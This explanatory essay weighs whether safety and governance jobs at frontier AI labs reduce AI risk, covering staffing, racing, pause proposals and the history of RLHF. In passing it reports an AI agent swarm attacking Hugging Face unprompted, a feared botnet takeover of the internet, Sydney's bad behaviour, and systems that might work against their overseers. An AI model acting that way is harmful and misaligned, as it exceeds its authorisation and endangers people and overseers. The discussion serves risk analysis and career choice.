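# Safety and governance jobs at frontier AI labs: can a capability leader also be a good place to reduce AI risk?

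## What do frontier labs do, and what safety and governance jobs do they offer?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known examples. They compete to build stronger models and sell access to them, and they also employ many of the people who study how such models could go wrong. Someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe may therefore find the most suitable job at a company they believe is helping to cause one. Career advisers, researchers and former employees have argued for years over whether to take such jobs.

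The list of frontier labs changes. In summer 2024, the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which published the review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in 2023 and has since revised it, counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and treated Mistral and xAI as contenders. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), which uses job adverts collected in March 2026, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as leading labs. The three companies on both lists are also the ones that, according to 80,000 Hours, have voiced concern about catastrophic risk (DeepMind only "to some extent"), adopted policies to reduce it and set up teams to work on it.

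DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a stated worry about AI and later became commercial leaders. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and one of its co-founders, Shane Legg, already ranked AI among the gravest threats of the century. Google bought it in 2014, and Google's sales force now distributes its Gemini models. OpenAI began as a research organisation for developing safe AI, but its need for outside money gradually shifted it towards its for-profit side, according to Fortune (2024). Dario Amodei, then a vice president of research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues over disagreements about safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), and they founded Anthropic in 2021. A year later about 40 people worked there. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.28 billion in revenue, according to Financial Express' *From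 AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and it was worth around $2 trillion once trading began, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

### The jobs, by what people do in them

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. In a typical week, one might train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then test ways to catch the misbehaviour or train it away. Interpretability researchers work on the same problem by searching the numbers a model computes internally for patterns that correspond to a concept, a plan or a lie. Both jobs are much like other machine-learning work, with a lot of coding, experiments that run overnight, and arguments about why a result failed to replicate.

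Other staff test models for dangerous capabilities. A tester writes tasks in fields such as virology or hacking, runs a model on them (often with its safeguards switched off), compares the results with what human experts can do, and reports how much the model would help somebody with bad intentions. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team does this work, and Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* describes vacancies there for researchers and for a threat modeller, who forecasts which risks new models will bring. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found OpenAI offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks. Amodei has singled out biological attack as the most worrying scenario, with possible casualties in the millions.

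Jobs related to testing include deciding what a model may answer and checking whether those limits hold. Anthropic advertised for a policy specialist in chemical weapons and explosives who would design guardrails, monitor them, and respond in real time when a user's requests seemed to be escalating. This job is closer to operations than to research, and some people would not count it as AI safety work. Counts of safety staff can therefore differ depending on whether they include such jobs.

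Information security staff protect the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies this file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security staff restrict who can access the weights, look for intruders, and attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The labs also offer two kinds of governance job. Internal governance staff write and apply the lab's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Each of the three labs has one: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's came first, in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced the other two. The staff who write these policies decide, for example, how much help with a bioweapon is enough to trigger stricter security. Those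 who apply them collect the test results before a release, judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and present the case to the executives who decide. Public policy staff work with people outside the lab. They meet officials, comment on draft laws and write research for legislators. 80,000 Hours credits such staff with useful work on the US executive order on AI, but warns of a conflict of interest, since they help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

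The people who do all this are a minority, since most jobs at a lab are capabilities work, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable or help the company grow. This includes engineers who train larger models and people who design products, negotiate data-centre contracts or sell subscriptions. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related roles were the largest category of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the year to March 2026, that category rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI also had 21 openings for people to work on its own chips, about 3% of its list, which implies some 700 openings in all and only about 50 in research.

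These are job adverts, which are a poor guide to who already works at a lab. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to ten hires or to none. They also don't give a separate share for safety jobs. The research share can't be used instead, because it includes research on making models more capable and may leave out security, policy and framework jobs listed under other headings.

A job's title alone also doesn't show whether the work reduces risk. 80,000 Hours thinks an operations manager who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company may well reduce risk. But a job with "safety" in its title may involve ordinary product work. Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company presents product or capabilities work as progress on safety.

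### How many people work on safety

We found no reliable count of safety staff at any of the three labs for late 2026. Anthropic's total workforce was about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which cites the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. We found no reliable total for OpenAI or DeepMind.

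The closest thing to an estimate of safety staffing comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson wrote in March that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and compared investment in their jobs to a rounding error. The figures usually cited with her column come second-hand from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which gives roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave around 170 for DeepMind and Anthropic together.

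The 3.4% figure is rough, because it depends heavily on what counts as safety work and the summary doesn't define it. A narrow definition would exclude the security engineers and the explosives specialist, while a broad one might include everyone who trains a chatbot to be polite. The figure is also dated, since Anthropic alone now employs nearly half as many people as all four companies did in Olson's estimate. Safety teams can also shrink quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. The estimate is still good enough to indicate scale, and in spring 2026 the labs seem to have had hundreds of safety staff in total, among many thousands of other employees.

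Published research is another possible yardstick. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the share of safety work in what each company publishes, but a lab that lists every paper in an index will look different from one that posts only selected results on its website, even if their researchers do the same work. Job adverts may be a better measure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's adverts, from which one could work out at least the safety share of new openings.

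### Why acceleration worries people

The danger is that a lab will finish a system capable of causing a catastrophe before researchers and governments know how to keep it under control. Acceleration means finishing such a system sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. Some people think the system may be finished at about the same time as we learn to control it, so a few months could decide the outcome. They therefore care about work that would look harmless in another industry.

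Amodei accepts the premise, although he runs one of the companies in the race. In a September 2026 essay quoted by Moran, he argued that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" and developers used the time for alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Capability restraint means slowing or halting the development of more powerful AI, whether by one company or by agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic does not plan to practise capability restraint alone, but will take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting access to its internal models, data and staff.

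80,000 Hours applies the argument to jobs and concludes that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies speed things up. Engineers do it directly. Salespeople, fundraisers and recruiters do it at one remove, because a more successful company can pay for more research. (80,000 Hours can hardly be accused of hostility to the labs: by its own disclosure, a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.)

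Some technical work accelerates AI progress more than other work. The same review ranks scaling first, meaning training larger models with more computing power and data. Better algorithms and better data also matter a good deal. Post-training work, such as fine-tuning a model or building an application on it, matters less, although good products attract the investment that pays for the next model. That ranking dates from 2024, and its low placement of post-training work now looks out of date. By March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson report, Anthropic was recruiting for several teams that build practice environments in which models learn new skills by trial and error after their main training run.

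Faster AI progress may not always be worse. If AI research slows while chip production does not, unused computing power builds up, which people in the field call a hardware overhang. A later breakthrough could then produce very capable systems almost overnight, leaving little time to study intermediate ones. Some also argue that having a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer, a large claim that needs separate treatment. In the original 2023 version of its review, 80,000 Hours considered both points and still guessed that the loss of time matters more. In the revised version, it keeps a rule of thumb against work whose primary effect is to speed up AI progress, but allows that the rule is not always decisive. Others reject any exceptions and think such work is wrong until somebody has a plan for making the result safe.

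### Company, role and person

Arguments about lab jobs often go wrong because people answer one question with evidence about another. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI is good for the world depends on how dangerous the company's models are, how it handles the risks, and what its rivals would do in its absence. Whether a particular role is good depends on what the person in it does and what results from that work. Whether a given person should take the role depends on their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if they accept and what would happen otherwise.

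Some jobs' value depends more than others' on whether the company itself does good. A communications officer or salesperson does good mainly by helping the employer succeed, so anyone who thinks the employer is harmful should think the job is harmful too. 80,000 Hours advises against such jobs unless the applicant has a lot of trust in the company's leadership and structures. But it guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, so even someone who thinks a lab should never have existed can want it to have good security.

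The personal question depends on facts that no job description contains. One is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. Another is career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make a person's later work more effective. Temperament and finances also matter, since a person who is easily swayed by colleagues, or who could not afford to resign, may do less good in the same job than someone more independent.

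Suppose a lab is hiring a security engineer to protect its model weights. Two engineers who could take the job both consider the lab reckless, but they agree that a theft would make matters worse because the thief would run the model without safeguards. The first has spent ten years defending networks against foreign intelligence services and is much stronger than the lab's next candidate. The second is only slightly stronger than that candidate, and she would be leaving a government institute that tests AI models and has nobody to replace her. Although they agree about the company and the role, the first engineer has a good case for accepting the job, and the second should probably stay where she is.

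## Does leading in capabilities let a lab reduce risk?

The two engineers in that example agreed that the lab was reckless. Dario Amodei and his colleagues, by contrast, started Anthropic in the hope that a company that built AI carefully could leave the world facing less risk than if the company did not exist, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The premise is that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any single company does. On this view, a careful company at the front can set an example that rivals copy, give warnings that people believe, use its models for defence and influence the law, and these gains are larger than the harm it does by adding to the race.

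In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He judged Anthropic net positive in expectation, meaning that its possible benefits outweigh its possible harms when each is weighted by its likelihood. He also thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building would destroy humanity's future, and he doubted that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

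These views are consistent, because Carlsmith compares the present race with the same race without Anthropic, and feels worse about the latter. He admits that the comparison can mislead anyone who ignores what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also thinks the only good reason to try to build superintelligence now is that somebody else may build it anyway, so the case for trying depends on whether that is true.

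### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get powerful AI first. He has argued this way before. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that an earlier Amodei essay committed Anthropic to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

The claim that somebody will eventually build powerful AI is hard to dispute, but it is much weaker as a claim about when that will happen. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI each strongly influence when dangerous systems arrive. Amodei himself says that a year or two matters a great deal. A lab that had brought the date forward by a year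 would have lost about as much time as he now hopes to regain.

Too many people can also use this argument to justify trying to lead. Anthropic does so by pointing to authoritarian governments. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. OpenAI itself began as the safe developer, and Anthropic's founders left it over safety. An April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, extends this pattern by urging careful researchers to quit Anthropic and start a safer lab with a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, a structure OpenAI has already tried.

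The argument justifies a lab only if that lab is more careful than the ones it would otherwise leave in front, so it can't justify every lab. But the labs judge their own carefulness. If five labs were ranked by how careful they are, four could truthfully point to a less careful one, and the lowest-ranked lab would dispute the ranking.

Carlsmith considers a game-theoretic version of the objection. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if everyone had held back. Perhaps each lab should therefore hold back, since that is what it wants every lab to do. Carlsmith thinks this argument fails because some competitors seem set on racing whatever anyone else does, so if one lab held back, not all the others would.

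That reply looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. In September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Their agreement committed them to nothing, but the labs also tie their conditions for stopping to what other labs do. In June, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic said it would favour a pause if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. OpenAI complains that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. If each company would slow down with the others but is afraid to do so alone, then "somebody else will build it" partly describes the labs' own choices, and an agreement could change them.

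### Do rivals copy a careful leader?

Amodei calls the copying the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that some candidates will praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits.

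Safety frameworks are the clearest case of apparent copying. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs within about a year of Anthropic's, which 80,000 Hours says "seems to have influenced" them. The order of events can't support a much stronger claim, since all three companies may have been responding to the same worries, but Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit.

But a framework requires little of a lab until a model crosses one of its thresholds, and Anthropic weakened its own policy as its models improved. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It relies instead on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as the removal of a core safety commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases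 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This argument has some merit, because a company well ahead of its rivals can stop for months and still be first, while one with a rival close behind may lose its place and gain the world very little time. But a company is most tempted to skip precautions when a rival is close, which is when the pledge now lapses. The change also gives companies that copied the stronger policy a respectable precedent for weakening theirs.

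A lab may also not have to lead to set an example. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works from behind, though with less force. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to settle for second place. He thinks that a lab racing to build superintelligence in order to spread good habits will also spread the racing, and that the habits are nowhere near good enough. Accepting some extra racing to spread the habits could be reasonable if they prevent most of the danger, but not if they fall as far short as he thinks.

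### Is a warning from the front more believable?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had started to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

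By "pacing" he did not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab takes in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
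3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The Anthropic co-founder would not trust China to slow down on its own. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, and said it didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

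By early December, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been working with employee-like access to Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic had also put off the main training run of its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security. It promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into improving later ones. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), admits that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses as a general rule, but says it prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor immediately.

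OpenAI, which had temporarily suspended training of its most capable models, published its own proposal on 30 November. Under the proposal, companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability levels. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't check its published scores because they come from internal code.

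Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In a September statement, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI had asked for shared international standards while naming an automated AI researcher as part of its first goal.

Rivals responded far more warmly than many industry leaders had to a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's lead contributed. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems only two months earlier, so the same warning from a university might also have been received better than usual. Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that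 purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

A lab's lead also gives people a reason to doubt its warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Earlier in the year, after Anthropic suggested a way to coordinate a global slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). According to PBS, Jacob Coxon, who did research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, says the two companies care more about beating each other than about safety. A leading lab may know more than anyone about what its models can do, but outsiders have to allow for its interests when they judge its claims, and they don't agree on how much.

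### Defence and the law

The case for leading is stronger for defence. A defender wants to find the weak point in a power company's software before an attacker with an equally good model does, and a leading lab can offer defenders its model first. 80,000 Hours adds that a lab could use early, reasonably safe systems for safety research and to watch for other risks, though it notes that people dispute whether this will work. Carlsmith also has doubts, because he expects researchers to find it harder and harder to check what such systems produce, and because some of the systems might be working against them.

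A lab can't confine a powerful model to defence either. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations relayed reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. This work differs from fixing software, though some people will regard it as defending democracies. Any advantage the lab gives defenders also lasts only until other developers catch up or somebody steals the model.

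Influence on the law is easier to check. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. In November he proposed five elements for legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Labs would also have to accept embedded evaluators, meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

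If Congress passed all this, it would be a strong point in favour of the leading lab. The objection is that Anthropic's lobbyists have been doing something else. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft from October that would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says he opposes broad limits on state laws and will make his five elements one of his top priorities, but these statements are too recent to count for much.

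Others object to the proposals themselves. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on as before with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that legislation had largely stalled as of late November, but that this could change when Democrats take over Congress in January, although Trump would still have a veto.

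### What does the lead add to the race?

Leading in capabilities also does harm. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. 80,000 Hours mentions that a responsible company moving fast might offset the harm by keeping less careful projects from entering the race, but xAI and others entered anyway.

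If the hardware-overhang argument is right, the harm is even smaller. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. If everyone stopped training for two years, developers would restart with four times as much. On this view, progress now makes later jumps in capabilities smaller.

A successful lab attracts investment that buys more chips, so racing now also adds to the hardware that makes later jumps possible. The argument overlooks this by assuming that chips will accumulate at the same rate whatever the labs do. A halt would presumably reduce orders for chips, and governments could limit chip production as part of the same agreement. The effect of a short delay is small anyway. At the assumed growth rate, Anthropic's six weeks would leave about 8% more computing power at the restart.

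Two things have changed since people first made the argument. Researchers now have models worth studying, which Amodei describes as a gold mine of insight into how AI goes wrong, so they would have something useful to examine during a delay. Racing has also not produced the gradual progress that the argument's proponents expected. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. Going faster through this period would leave less time to study the intermediate models, and the argument is meant to protect that time.

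Restarting training could still be very dangerous if governments stopped all large training runs for years, let chip stocks grow and then lifted the ban all at once. They could avoid that danger by also restricting chips and letting training resume in steps, so it is not a reason for a lab to hurry now.

### Should a lab shut down instead?

Some people worried about AI want a frontier lab to close and announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe. Governments would find this warning harder to dismiss than one from a company that keeps selling the product. Rivals who say they can't slow down alone would also see that another lab had. In a milder version, the lab stops building stronger models and spends all its remaining money on safety research and international coordination.

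An obvious objection is that if one lab shut down alone, the others would keep racing. They could hire its researchers and take over its computing power. If the lab that closed was the most careful one, its influence on the others would be lost, as would any safety work that needs access to the newest models. Supporters of the proposal answer that much safety research can use existing models, and that the labs' current safety work isn't reducing the chance of an AI takeover by much. Sceptics have also suggested that the public would think a loss-making business was using an excuse to close. That is less convincing for Anthropic now, since Karpf notes that it has had two profitable quarters in a row.

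The disagreement depends on how governments would react if a lab stopped, which nobody knows. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself, has said that clear signs of malice in an AI capable of unlimited harm would be enough for him to stop. In less certain cases, he would ask whether stopping would lead to serious regulation or merely to ridicule. Trump refused even a slowdown in response to Amodei's September essay, but that doesn't settle the question, because a call to slow down from a company that keeps releasing models is a much weaker signal than a closure.

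Carlsmith does not want Anthropic to close now, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out even if no other lab does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That assurance is harder to rely on now that the old pledge is gone, because outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a written threshold far more easily than whether its leaders have changed their minds.

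### What would show that a lead had lowered risk?

The best evidence would be rivals adopting a burdensome safeguard because the leader had it, and keeping it once it began to hurt their business. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators comes closest so far, since Altman matched it within a day. But such a promise is easy to make, and the evidence would be much stronger if the evaluators' findings delayed a profitable release at both companies.

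Anthropic's delayed training run is another test of whether a lead helps a lab reduce risk. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have lost part of its lead without slowing the field. If they delay their own runs for comparable safety work, Anthropic's lead will have given everyone some more time. Outsiders would need verifiable training and capability figures from every lab to tell which happened.

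Defenders would also need to estimate how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because Anthropic exists. It would help to know whether rivals brought forward training runs or raised more money because of its models, or would have done so anyway. Internal planning documents might show this, and an embedded evaluator could perhaps see them. Without such an estimate, defenders can list real benefits and still be wrong about the net effect.

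Bullock proposes a test that relies only on public information. He suggests that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong safety laws, but hopes he is wrong.

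## Does safety work at a lab speed up capabilities?

Safety staff at a lab can speed up AI progress indirectly, even if they don't build stronger models themselves. Someone who thinks Anthropic or OpenAI is making the race worse might therefore add to the problem by taking a safety job there. A technique that makes a model behave better may make it more useful too, and the extra sales help pay for the next model. A discovery about how models work may lead to a better way to train them. A respected safety team may help the lab hire good engineers and reassure regulators. The best-documented case is a training method that safety researchers began developing at OpenAI in 2017.

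### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. It can then write fluently, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains it further to give answers that people like:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. In an interview with Long Ouyang, who worked on the method at OpenAI, Arize, a software company, heard that this step is useful for getting started but not strictly necessary.
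2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people say which they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

*B-Pref* (2021) gives the formula behind the third step. If the reward model scores two answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

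$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. The model can then score any number of new answers without human help, which keeps labour costs low. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained simulated agents rather than chatbots, put the labour for 5,000 human judgements at about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

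Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) why he regarded it as alignment research. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on costly human judgements was impractical. He expected simple RLHF to run into problems eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and because a model might behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone to stop it. He hoped to fix this with more elaborate methods, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work. Those methods also learn from expensive human feedback, so researchers had to get the simple version working first.

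OpenAI later applied RLHF to its GPT-3 model and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presents this as aligning the model with what users intend, and adds that good behaviour is especially important for models used in hundreds of applications. By then, the alignment goal and the commercial goal were hard to tell apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

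### Did RLHF bring dangerous AI closer?

RLHF brought dangerous AI closer only if it contributed to ChatGPT's success, that success led companies to spend more on stronger models, and nobody else would soon have produced an equally good method.

ChatGPT seems to have succeeded more because it was easy to use than because it was unusually capable. John Schulman, whose team built it, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that OpenAI had already finished training the much stronger GPT-4, so nobody there was very excited about the chatbot. He thinks the public took to it because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made things up slightly less. RLHF probably helped with both, but so did the simple chat window.

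Christiano plays down RLHF's part because he thinks a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The model underneath ChatGPT was also considerably better than the original GPT-3. People hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, so he expected some product to surprise them soon, probably GPT-4 at the latest. More generally, he argues that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up capabilities, so their work should account for only a small part of total progress unless the details of a case show otherwise.

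A critic whom Christiano calls Oliver disagreed in the comments on the post. He pointed out that Anthropic was the only leading lab besides OpenAI to have built its own RLHF system, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. This makes it harder to argue that others would have done the same work anyway. He later added the example of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. If Microsoft had trained Sydney only on sample conversations, as another commenter guessed, then imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. Although this is a single product and the argument depends on a guess about how Microsoft built it, it counts against Christiano's claim.

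Oliver's and Christiano's estimates were surprisingly close. Oliver guessed that ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Oliver was assuming total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, which made the extra money an increase of 2–5%. Christiano then guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Oliver guessed eight to sixteen, partly because he expected the extra money to go into more dangerous research than most AI investment does, and partly because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

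Oliver also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least four to eight weeks of acceleration. Christiano estimated only the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020, and would "wildly guess" that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Neither had data on what investors would have done without ChatGPT. But on Oliver's figures, one safety technique sped up AI by about as much as the six weeks by which Anthropic has now postponed its next main training run.

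Christiano concedes that safety researchers might have done better to wait, leaving RLHF to others and working on something else in the meantime. Most of the methods he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well until models were much larger, and he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. If so, RLHF sped up capabilities well before it produced much of its safety benefit. He also thinks critics have a better case against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all than against their work on RLHF.

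### Can findings about models become training methods?

Safety research could speed up AI progress even without increasing sales, if the lab's other staff learn something from it that improves the next model. Joe Rogero, who tells software engineers never to work at a frontier lab, made this argument in 2025. If interpretability researchers work out how a model arrives at its answers, engineers could use that knowledge to make models more efficient. Remmelt Ellen, who argues against doing safety research at these labs in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, adds that a researcher who studies a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of building it.

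A safety finding can speed up capabilities much only if it reaches the people who train models and they wouldn't soon have worked it out themselves. Rogero and Ellen don't name a training method that began with such a finding. The risk from interpretability research is plausible but so far hypothetical.

There is more evidence about scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A method that helps people check answers to very hard questions also lets engineers train models on those questions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) note in *Safetywashing* that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" for techniques that improve a model's mathematics. They also examine GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that its creators intended for realistic oversight experiments, but Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) use it in *Safety, or Just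 Capability?* to measure what a model knows.

Tests for dangerous abilities carry a similar risk. A good hacking test contains a realistic task and an automatic way of telling whether the model succeeded. The practice environments that Anthropic has been hiring people to build need the same two things, so a capabilities team that got hold of a test could use it to train models.

### Does a good safety team help a lab recruit and lobby?

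Ellen also objects that looking serious about safety makes it easier for a lab to recruit idealistic people for capabilities work, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. The objection applies even to research that no engineer ever reads.

He gives no data, but Amodei's account partly supports his point about recruitment. Amodei says that candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and most jobs there are capabilities work. The effect on the whole field depends on what those recruits would have done otherwise. If they would have joined OpenAI, Anthropic's reputation has mostly moved talent from one lab to another, but if they would have stayed out of the industry, it has brought more people into the race.

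The claim about regulators is harder to test. Some officials may well be more lenient with a lab because it has a safety team, but safety staff also publish findings that give officials reasons to worry, and nobody seems to have worked out which effect is larger.

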